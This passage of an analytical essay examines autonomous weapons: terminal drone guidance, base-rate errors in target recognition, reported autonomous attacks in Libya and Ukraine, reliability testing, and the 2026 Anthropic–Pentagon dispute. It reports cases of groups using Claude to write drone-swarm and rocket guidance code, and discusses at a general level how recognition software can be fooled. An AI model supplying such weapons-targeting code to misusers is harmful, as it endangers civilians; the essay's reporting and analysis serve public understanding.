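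Wreckage is still much better evidence than a manufacturer's marketing claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted coordinated swarms from 2021, but CSIS found no sign that it ever fielded one.

A person still selects the target for most drones in the war in Ukraine. In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own, although software performed several of these functions well. One developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called this "task-level autonomy". Another said both sides already had the full capability but were not using it widely.

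### Steering to impact

Terminal guidance is the most widespread part. Once an operator has locked on to something, the software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and corrects the flight path, without having to identify what the patch shows. The basic Molniya system that CSIS examined follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it. It could follow either a tractor or a tank, so the operator has to tell them apart before locking on.

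The missiles of 2018 could do this, but cheap drones generally could not, and even in 2024 few had the software. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that, of nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered that year, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, which took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Trench Art, an online publication on military affairs, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range Ukrainian drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. CSIS found that every mass-produced Molniya, a Russian drone, now has basic guidance of this kind. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, and a Lancet about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

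It is harder to establish how well automatic guidance works, because a video of a hit doesn't show whether a person or the software was steering. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about a feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach, even against fast armoured vehicles. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast sea drone thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

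### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose an area holds 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. A detector finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes only 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It flags 19 military vehicles (95% × 20) and about 20 civilian ones (2% × 980), so about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian.

Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1 in this area, so the detector's small error rate produces as many mistakes as there are real targets. Statisticians call the share of real targets in the population the base rate. If a developer had tested the same detector on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, only about 2 per cent of its targets would have been wrong. The test would have been fair, but it would have greatly understated the share of wrong targets in this area, where the base rate is far lower.

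The table shows variations of the invented example. In every row, the detector still finds 95 per cent of what it looks for. In the last row, it looks only for tanks and is assumed to mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, since few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

| Search | Real targets found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flagged vehicles that are civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
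| Original area: 1,000 vehicles, 20 military | 19 | 19.6 | 51% |
| City: 10,000 vehicles, 20 military | 19 | 199.6 | 91% |
| Small area near the front: 40 vehicles, 15 military | 14.25 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Original area, tanks only: 1,000 vehicles, 5 tanks | 4.75 | 0.98 | 17% |

Restricting the area helps most here, but the weapon misses the five military vehicles outside it. Somebody also has to know where the other fifteen are likely to be, so the commander in effect does part of the recognising in advance. That knowledge can go out of date. If 500 refugees' cars drive through the small area after launch, the detector will flag about ten of them, and the civilian share of flagged vehicles will rise from 3 per cent to about 42 per cent with no change in the software.

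Restricting the weapon to tanks makes the false-alarm rate twenty times lower, as the last row shows, but one target in six is still civilian because tanks are rarer than military vehicles in general. If the search were also restricted to the small area, and that area contained four tanks and 25 civilian vehicles, fewer than one target in a hundred would be civilian. The Harpy relied on both restrictions, because its users chose the search area and few civilian objects transmit like a military radar.

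The percentages also assume that the enemy does not try to fool the detector, which would change both error rates.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

In a village of 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, a weapon that detects people perfectly but does not distinguish fighters from civilians would flag all 1,000. It would make no errors in recognising people, but 98 per cent of its targets would be civilians.

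Recognising the type of object is enough to decide whether to attack some targets, but helps little with others. Detecting a military radar's signal is nearly enough to decide. A tank is usually a lawful target too, but it may belong to one's own side, or its crew may be climbing out to surrender. A fuel tank looks much the same at an army depot and at a petrol station, but whether it is a military object depends on who uses the fuel. Whether a person is a lawful target can change from one moment to the next.

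Developers could presumably train a network to recognise some visible signs of a person's status, such as raised hands or a red cross on an armband. But an unconscious soldier cannot raise their hands, and Scharre's objection about fake surrenders applies to any signal that is known to stop a machine from attacking.

A deeper problem is that the training method needs correctly labelled examples, which people can't always provide. They can recognise a tank in a picture, but often can't tell from drone footage whether a man crossing a field is a fighter, and perhaps nobody ever finds out. A network trained on such labels would learn to reproduce the labellers' guesses, and testing it against the same labels would make it appear accurate.

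There is good evidence that machines can recognise objects, but it is very hard to find evidence that any weapon can judge a person's status. CSIS described the V2U's software as recognising vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, none of which distinguishes a civilian from a fighter. The Russian swarm software that Anthropic found in 2026, described below, sorted its targets into "enemy" and "friendly". As Anthropic describes it, the software had no class for civilians, so it would have had to label a civilian as one or the other. Neither organisation describes a trial in which a weapon told a civilian from a fighter or spared somebody who was wounded. Armed forces may have run such trials in secret, but a claim that a weapon can do this would need a trial to support it.

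The nearest thing to a published test of sorting people is in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), though it involved no weapon. Researchers gave language models invented social-media posts from two fictional protest movements. The models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, and whether each person was of interest to an intelligence service, an associate of someone who was, or neither. The best model took about 11 minutes on a typical case, while a human analyst would have needed about two and a half hours just to read the material.

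The models made some progress with this judgement about people, but they had thousands of words about each case, and being of interest to a spy agency does not make someone a lawful target. A drone arriving over a village has only a few seconds of video of strangers. Better vision software would extract more from that video, but it could not supply facts the video does not contain.

### Who can build them

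In 2018 Scharre inferred from a high-school robotics lab that individuals could build crude autonomous weapons. The history of the Molniya, a Russian drone, supports him, at least for the guidance. Volunteers and civilian engineers designed it in garages, outside the official arms industry, and its use in combat was first reported in May 2024. The Russian state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved effective. Kronshtadt, a company with state contracts and ties to research institutes, did much worse, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

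Most of the technology involved is civilian. CSIS traced 705 AI-related parts recovered from Russian drones and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States. The Lancet's software seems to share its origins with a system the drone's manufacturer sells for spotting fires and inspecting energy infrastructure.

Writing the software used to require scarce specialists, but AI models now do some of the work. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes customers the company had banned. One group, probably freelancers in Russia, began developing a swarm of small attack drones in mid-May 2026. They used Anthropic's model Claude to write and test much of the software, including code to coordinate the drones, guide their final approach and locate enemy drone pilots.

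The group designed the swarm to attack without human approval. Onboard software could select targets and give the command to detonate, and its target categories included "person". The developers trained the recognition network on combat footage from the internet, and their demonstrations repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the strike location.

Anthropic judged that they were a small specialised team with links to a regional university, not a Russian state body. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and two state-backed technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of their nine accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

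The account shows that a few people with relevant skills could attempt a whole autonomous swarm, but not that they could build a good one. The team tested its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real electronics, but Anthropic describes no flight and gives no figures for how accurate the recognition was. Another case in the account shows what can go wrong after the coding. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of human engineers to develop guidance for a rocket, and then test-fired one. The test apparently failed, since within hours the group was asking Claude why.

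Anthropic also found that hackers, whom it linked to a known Russian espionage group, had stolen a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days studying how it worked. They had broken into the email of at least two makers of drone components.

Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software. The company's own experiments, which give some idea of the models' current ability, asked models to write guidance code for a simulated drone and let them revise it after each flight. The target vehicle was already marked for the drone, so the experiments tested steering, not target selection.

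The drone hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches when it ran code from Claude Opus 5, the best of the models in this test. The rate fell to 47 per cent when the car moved at a steady speed and to 8 per cent when its colours blended into the surroundings. Nearly every attempt by every model failed against camouflage, evasive driving and decoys. Over all nine settings, the drone hit the target on 20 per cent of launches with code from Opus 5 and on 1.6 per cent with code from Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

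Anthropic called these results a floor because each model worked alone, with no internet access and no human partner to correct its mistakes. But the drone existed only in a simulation, and a real group would still need materials and somewhere to build it. The gap between the two models also matters because the maker of a downloadable model cannot stop someone from running a copy at home. Anthropic could shut the Russian team's accounts because Claude runs on computers that it controls or can cut off.

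## Cases in which machines have chosen targets in war

Weapons have reportedly chosen their own targets in combat, though Anthropic described no flight by the Russian developers' swarm. The main reports are from Libya in 2020 and from two places in Ukraine: the front near Bakhmut in about 2024, and Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In each case, people decided where and when to send the weapon, but it is uncertain how much they left to the software after that. The evidence ranges from a few sentences in a UN report to the contents of a captured computer.

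### Libya, 2020

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, who led an army based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli. The Government of National Accord, which the UN recognized and Turkey armed, held the city. On 27 March 2020 it announced a counter-offensive, and armed drones later pursued Haftar's units as they retreated.

In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. According to the Panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross,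 reprints the Panel's passage.

The Panel's wording is weak evidence for what several news outlets suggested that spring, that machines might have hunted people by themselves for the first time. The Panel wrote "or", so any particular attack may have come from a remotely piloted aircraft. Its sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do without a link, but not whether anyone used them that way.

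The Panel also does not say in this passage that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took the Panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the Panel used that phrase about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

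It is also unclear how the Panel knew about the programming. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that the report offered "scant technical detail". According to the commentary, the drones might have searched for targets and distinguished between many kinds, as the manufacturer claimed they could, or they might only have locked on to something in the camera's view and followed it, much as a heat-seeking missile does. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, an article on a defence news site, says the allegations came from people whose names were confidential.

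STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, told reporters that Turkey could technically field such a capability but attacked only targets it had identified with complete certainty. He said humans also controlled the flight to the target. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in combat in Libya several times. They said that the drones, contrary to Demir's account, flew themselves to the target area, and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

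The Turkish accounts agree that humans chose the targets but disagree about who flew the drones. Turkey and STM also had reasons to play down the episode, partly because sending the drones to Libya broke the arms embargo. However, STM's description of the Kargu-2, which mentions machine learning and lists "person" among the possible targets, is marketing and shows at most what the drone was built to do.

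Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who helped bring the passage to public attention, thought the Panel had heavily implied that the attack used machine learning. McDonald was more sceptical. But Kallenborn acknowledged in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. A Kargu-2 looks the same whether it picks its own target or is manually controlled, he told The Verge, so even an eyewitness could not have known which had happened. Finding out would probably require the operators' records.

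The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, called it misguided to argue over whether a robot had killed someone. It examined whether the drones could have complied with the law of war, a pressing question when the targets are retreating soldiers, some of them wounded or trying to surrender. Software might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, but some wounded soldiers cannot drop theirs. The commander could avoid most of the danger to civilians by sending the drones only where there are no civilians, but this would not protect soldiers who can no longer fight.

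### Near Bakhmut, in 2024 or earlier

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine New Scientist that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian forces near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no human involved after launch. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

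By his account, the drones flew several kilometres to an area people had chosen, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones sent back no video and nobody could call them off, which makes them fully autonomous weapons.

Taken literally, this means the software detected soldiers or vehicles but did not assess whether they were lawful targets. The people who sent the drones had already decided that anything the software detected there could be attacked. That decision may have been reasonable on a stretch of the front where they expected to find only Russian troops, but the drones could just as easily have attacked a Ukrainian patrol or a family that had stayed behind.

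Since there was no video, the Ukrainians sent human-piloted drones over the area afterwards to check the result. Kokhanovskyy said they concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Pilots who arrive later can see bodies and a wrecked truck, but they may not be able to tell whether a quadcopter, a shell or another drone caused the damage. They also can't see what the software had detected. If the soldiers were in the truck or standing beside it, drones that recognised only vehicles might have killed them too. In his summary, Kokhanovskyy accounted for three targets at most and didn't say what happened to the rest of the ten drones.

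In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Gerald Mako notes that the whole claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He thinks the government is unlikely to confirm it, since Ukraine officially keeps a human in the decision. A weapon with no data link also leaves few operator logs or video recordings to examine later.

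Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he had a reason to make the technology sound impressive. But he was admitting to something his own government's rules did not allow, and if he had invented the result, he would probably have claimed more than a couple of soldiers and a truck. Software available in 2024 could do what he described, at least if the drones simply attacked whatever they detected. His account is probably true in outline, but it has only one source.

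The date of the test is also uncertain. Mako puts it around mid-2024, and Tom's Hardware gives 2024. *Ukraine’s AI ‘Terminator’ Drones Score First Autonomous Kills*, an article by the equipment seller Chase Tactical, says the test took place about two years before the disclosure, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. But Ukraine's counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. By mid-2024 the Russians were attacking, and Chasiv Yar was one of the towns they were trying to take. Either the test was earlier than most reports say, or "counter-offensive" refers to a small local attack.

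One possible explanation is that somebody confused two events. In the blog post *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, geopolemic points out that similar drones were already reported to have attacked vehicles in 2023, and that in 2024 the drones were new in targeting people directly. Checking the story against either army's records would require knowing which week to look at, and nobody has published that.

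Kokhanovskyy described the attack as a one-time test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the Ukrainians had found drones more effective with a human in the loop. That may be right, but the government's rules could also explain why they stopped. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 drones for intercepting aerial targets, requires a human only at the last step, according to an earlier report in Small Wars Journal (2026).

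By the autumn, some writers were treating the story as fact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, wrote without qualification that the machines had killed "at least two combatants", although the source was still Kokhanovskyy.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better because parts of the weapons survived. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous versions of the Molniya, its cheap fixed-wing attack drone, against the city since May 2026. Ukrainian units first shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), which also promotes the interceptors they used. The units reported that the Russians usually launched up to ten at a time and that the drones were hard to detect.

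On 3 July the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov published a picture of an autonomous Molniya drone and warned that Russia had begun using these drones on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. He added that drone detectors would no longer help, as Костенко (2026) reports in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. Many detectors pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot.

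Three days later a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on the work of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

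1. The drones carried cameras but had no antenna for communicating with an operator.
2. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting a radio signal. So nobody was receiving video from them by radio.
3. Inside the wrecks was a small Nvidia computer, a civilian product designed for robots and computer vision, which could analyse the camera's pictures on board.
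4. Its memory was not encrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation.
5. Its code showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the software to recognise and attack. These reportedly included propane tanks.

The investigators concluded that an operator had assigned the petrol station and left the exact target to the software.

The first two steps are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones. An explosion can destroy an antenna, but that wouldn't explain why all six drones sent no radio signals before it. Some drones in this war trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, which would explain the missing signals, but investigators would probably have noticed the cable's spool.

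The Nvidia computer is weaker evidence, because a drone would also need a computer like it to navigate by pictures of the ground or to follow a target that a person had already picked. Ukrainian military intelligence also reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile. The claim that the software selected targets therefore depends mostly on the code. If the experts read the code correctly, it shows what the drone was built to do, but not what the software detected on this flight. A drone that could not recognise targets could still have followed the stored terrain pictures to the petrol station and dived at a fixed point.

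The investigators were all from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Outsiders could check only some of their work. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two of the drones, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, and said that resellers sold them in Russia but it did not. Its confirmation does not establish what software the computers were running. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions anyone outside Ukraine examining the code.

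The Ukrainian account is more credible because descriptions of this kind of drone predate the deaths. Ukrainians had already recovered similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, and Beskrestnov had published his warning. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. CSIS had earlier inferred that another Russian drone, the V2U, selects its own targets, but nobody had reported deaths from such attacks.

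The Insider adds that the drone never reached its target, because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. So even if the software had chosen a propane tank, it did not choose the three people who died, and there is no sign that it detected them. The person who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city had already put anyone nearby in danger, and a perfect hit on a propane tank might have killed more people. A human pilot might have avoided the building, or seen people through the camera and turned away, but might also have gone ahead, since the petrol station was the assigned destination.

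### Crimea and later reports

At the end of July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine was running its own tests of systems that select targets independently. Meduza reported that the tests were taking place in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. In the same interview, Fedorov argued that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*).

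His statement is more credible than a manufacturer's because he had until recently been responsible for the armed forces. But he didn't say which weapons Ukraine is testing, what they may attack or whether a person can stop them. By late August there were no reports of deaths from these attacks, but that is weak evidence that nobody had died, since Russia controls the territory and Ukrainian investigators can't go there.

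Castellanos-Jankiewicz, arguing for a treaty in mid-November, still cited the killings near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported in September that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and bombed it, using a map drawn by a human. This seems to have been a trial, not an attack in war.

The known cases are probably not the only ones. About a year passed between the attacks in Libya and the Panel's report, and about two years or more between the Bakhmut test and its disclosure. The Zaporizhzhia investigation took only seven weeks, but Russia had sent many drones to a city Ukraine controlled, and some failed to explode. A fully autonomous weapon that explodes on its target far behind the lines may leave nothing to distinguish it from an ordinary drone.

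### What both sides use in quantity

As of August 2026, according to Meduza, Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only to guide drones on their final approach to targets that operators had chosen. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that Russia began using machine vision with the Lancet in mid to late 2023, and that such drones still relied on people to distinguish targets. Much of the change since then has been in the number of drones with this software, although the V2U and the new Molniyas suggest that the software has also improved.

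Some weapons now leave the operator very little to do. In June 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, over Kharkiv Oblast. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), citing an announcement by Fedorov, then defence minister, reported that software automated 95 per cent of the engagement, from launch to impact, and that the operator only had to click once. The manufacturer went from prototype to this combat trial in less than a year. But the target was an uncrewed aircraft, and it is far easier to authorise a machine to attack one of those than to attack a person.

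Beskrestnov's warning in July about "mass" use of autonomous Molniyas is hard to reconcile with the statement that only terminal guidance was in use at scale. He may have meant only that there were suddenly many of them over one city. Nobody seems to have published a count, and the Ukrainian units said only that the launches came at various times of day. If we assume that Russia launched ten autonomous Molniyas twice a day, the total would be about 600 a month. This would be more than a quarter of the 2,200 Molniya-2s it reportedly launched in September 2025, though still a small part of all the drones in the war.

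### Which kind of feasibility the cases establish

The cases show only that a machine can complete an attack without human help, which is the least demanding sense of feasibility. The Harpy could already do this against radars. The drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia are good evidence that Russia has built cheap weapons meant to do it against objects that a camera can recognise, even though the drone that killed three people missed its target. The evidence for attacks on people is Kokhanovskyy's account, which is plausible because detecting a person in a video is not hard for modern software. But the account rests on his word alone, and he had an interest in promoting the test.

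These cases provide almost no evidence of how often the software chose the wrong target. Calculating an error rate would require the number of launches, the targets the software chose and how many of those choices were wrong. Kokhanovskyy reported ten launches and gave a rough list of what was destroyed, and the Ukrainian investigators could say little about which targets the Molniyas' software had chosen in flight.

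There is even less evidence that a machine can apply the law of war. Near Bakhmut, the software reportedly attacked whatever it detected. In Zaporizhzhia, its developers had apparently trained it to look for propane tanks, which are common at petrol stations.

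## How reliable these weapons are and how that can be tested

The reports from Libya and Ukraine contain no error rates, so evidence of how reliable these weapons are has to come from elsewhere. Engineers know a good deal about how recognition software fails, and statisticians can calculate how many trials it takes to establish an error rate. A few organisations have published hit rates for drones, but these mostly measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether it was the right target.

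### How learned recognition goes wrong

A neural network is most reliable on images that resemble its training examples. One trained on summer footage may do badly in snow, at dusk, or with a burnt-out vehicle lying on its side. A network can also learn the wrong feature. If most training pictures of military lorries show them on muddy tracks, it may rely partly on the mud, and its developers may not notice until it identifies a farmer's lorry as military.

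The usual remedy is to retrain the network on recent footage. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own data from the front. This brings the training examples closer to what the drones will encounter, but developers have to keep retraining the models as the front changes.

The enemy also tries to defeat recognition. Camouflage mostly causes a weapon to overlook real targets. It defeated nearly every attempt in Anthropic's simulations, even though the target was already marked. Decoys cause a weapon to attack worthless targets, and they may be cruder than dummies meant to fool a person because they only have to reproduce the features the network relies on. Neither trick necessarily harms civilians, but making the software less strict so that it catches half-hidden tanks may, because it will also flag more tractors.

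Someone who has a copy of the network can search it for weaknesses. An enemy might get a copy from wreckage, since *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the software in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was readable. Engineers could then test thousands of paint patterns on a computer, without risking any vehicles, and keep the ones that lower the score most. Even a list of the objects the software looks for is useful, since the owner of a petrol station could then box in the propane tanks. Encryption would make the software harder to read, but an enemy can still learn something by watching what the drones attack.

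Any weakness found this way exists in every drone that runs the same version of the software. A source quoted by Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, said that most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet, a loitering munition, used AI guidance and targeting. Its US manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed the guidance and targeting software itself. A fault in that software could affect most Hornet strikes.

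Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that another reason machine-learning weapons are unpredictable is that they adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. That fairly describes programs that keep learning by trial and error. It fits a drone's recognition network less well if the developers froze its parameters before launch, because the network then responds to the same image the same way every time. Its behavior is still hard to predict because nobody can list all the images it will encounter.

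### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon picks the wrong target in a fraction p of its attacks, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below p, testers need enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 with one error.

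A few successful attacks are weak evidence that a weapon is reliable. Even if all ten quadcopters near Bakhmut had attacked proper targets, which Kokhanovskyy did not claim, their true error rate could still have been as high as about 26 per cent.

Three thousand trials are affordable for some weapons. If each trial used up a drone, 3,000 would cost about $900,000 with the first Molniyas, at $300 each, and $150 million with Lancets. Testers can save money by flying drones without warheads or by running the software on recorded video, but the trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames of the same tank, filmed on one flight, are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one trial. If testers divide 3,000 error-free trials equally among six kinds of weather and terrain, the 500 trials of each kind show only that the error rate in those conditions is below about six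 in a thousand.

The harder problem is that the rule assumes later attacks will resemble the trials. A hypothetical network might misidentify half the vehicles under one kind of netting and make no other mistakes. If the netting appeared in one test scene out of 5,000, the error rate would be one in 10,000, and the network would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. The testers would then be right to report an error rate below one in a thousand. But if the enemy discovered the weakness, perhaps from captured software, and put the netting on every vehicle, the error rate would rise to 50 per cent, even though the test was sound and the weapon had not changed.

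Software updates cause a similar problem, because retraining a network to fix one mistake can introduce another. Strictly speaking, testers then have to start again, which would mean 100 new trials a day if a new version came out every month. They can rerun old trials automatically and add new ones only for whatever has changed, but this requires knowing what the change affected, which is difficult in a network with millions of parameters.

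A more informative test would give a hostile team a copy of the software, some vehicles and a few weeks to try to defeat the software. This would show how quickly the error rate can rise, which a commander probably needs to know more than the average error rate on a quiet test range. It would not predict the error rate in the next war, since the real enemy may be cleverer or have more time.

### One fault in 400 drones

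If testing can't rule out a sudden rise in errors, the harm depends largely on how soon somebody can stop the attacks. A hypothetical army has 400 drones whose software normally picks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. After the enemy changes tactics, the software picks the wrong target in 40 per cent of attacks, and every drone has the same fault.

The army could launch the drones one at a time, check each result and stop after the first wrong attack, or it could launch all 400 together with no communication link back to base. The table shows the expected number of wrong attacks.

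| Situation | Stopped after the first error | All 400 launched together |
|---|---|---|
| Software works normally | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Shared fault | 1 | 160 |
| 5 per cent chance of the shared fault | 0.36 | 8.4 |

While the software works normally, checking each result makes hardly any difference. The chance of at least one error in 400 attacks is about 33 per cent, and the army that checks stops after the first error. With the fault, that army makes one wrong attack before it stops, while the army that doesn't check makes 160 (40% × 400). The last row assumes that the army doesn't know whether the software has the fault. This unlikely fault accounts for 8 of the 8.4 wrong attacks expected from the fleet.

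The careful army has a one-in-three chance of halting a fleet that has no unusual fault, and launching drones one at a time is slow and gives the enemy time to react. An army could compromise by launching them in groups of 20 and checking the results before sending the next group. If the fleet had the fault, that army would make about eight wrong attacks before it stopped.

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a wrong attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming has cut the link, nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. An inspection afterwards, like the one near Bakhmut, may not show whether a wrecked vehicle was a proper target. An army that can't recognise its wrong attacks could make all 160 of them even if it launched its drones one at a time.

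### Published hit rates

The best-known figures for AI-guided drones come from a March 2025 CSIS study, which put the success rate of Ukrainian strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a successful strike takes nearly seven drones on average without autonomous navigation and between one and two with it. Because the percentages are so round, they look more like estimates by people involved in the war than a count of launches.

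CSIS also noted that the precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of its target, not at a particular point on it. The improvement is still plausible, because the software keeps a drone flying when it would otherwise be lost to jamming or an unskilled pilot. But at that time a person usually chose the target, and a drone that accurately hit the wrong lorry would count as a success.

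Better statistics are available for Russia's Shahed-type drones, which mostly fly to coordinates set before launch. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* compares hits with launches. In December 2025 about 17 per cent of all the drones launched hit something, or 28 per cent counting only those built to strike. The overall rate fell to 5 per cent in some very large attacks and some that went deep into Ukraine, and it reached 66 per cent on 9 August. The hit rate of the same family of drones can therefore vary more than tenfold with the attack and the defences, although these figures do not test AI recognition. A buyer would learn little from a single hit rate for an AI-guided drone without details of the attack and the defences.

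Anthropic's simulated drones hit far less often, but those trials tested only how well code written by AI models could steer the drones, so the results can't be compared with CSIS's.

None of these figures measures how often software chooses the wrong target, partly because of secrecy. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software in loitering munitions can do and whether anyone has used its unsupervised modes in combat. Manufacturers also have an obvious reason to publicize hits but not mistakes.

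### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 a public dispute arose over the reliability of a much more general kind of AI. Anthropic's model Claude can process text and images on almost any subject, so in principle it could use a patrol report or an intercepted message that a drone's recognition network couldn't interpret. This breadth also makes Claude harder to test, because testers can't easily assemble a representative sample of the situations it could face.

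The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. Without proper oversight, he wrote, such weapons could not be relied on for the judgement that professional troops show every day. He nevertheless called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove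 critical to American defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his emails to the department, in which he based the restrictions on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The statement gives no error rates. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that the company argued in its lawsuit that it had not tested Claude for this kind of use. The lack of testing is a good reason for a supplier not to vouch for a product, but it is weaker evidence that the product would fail.

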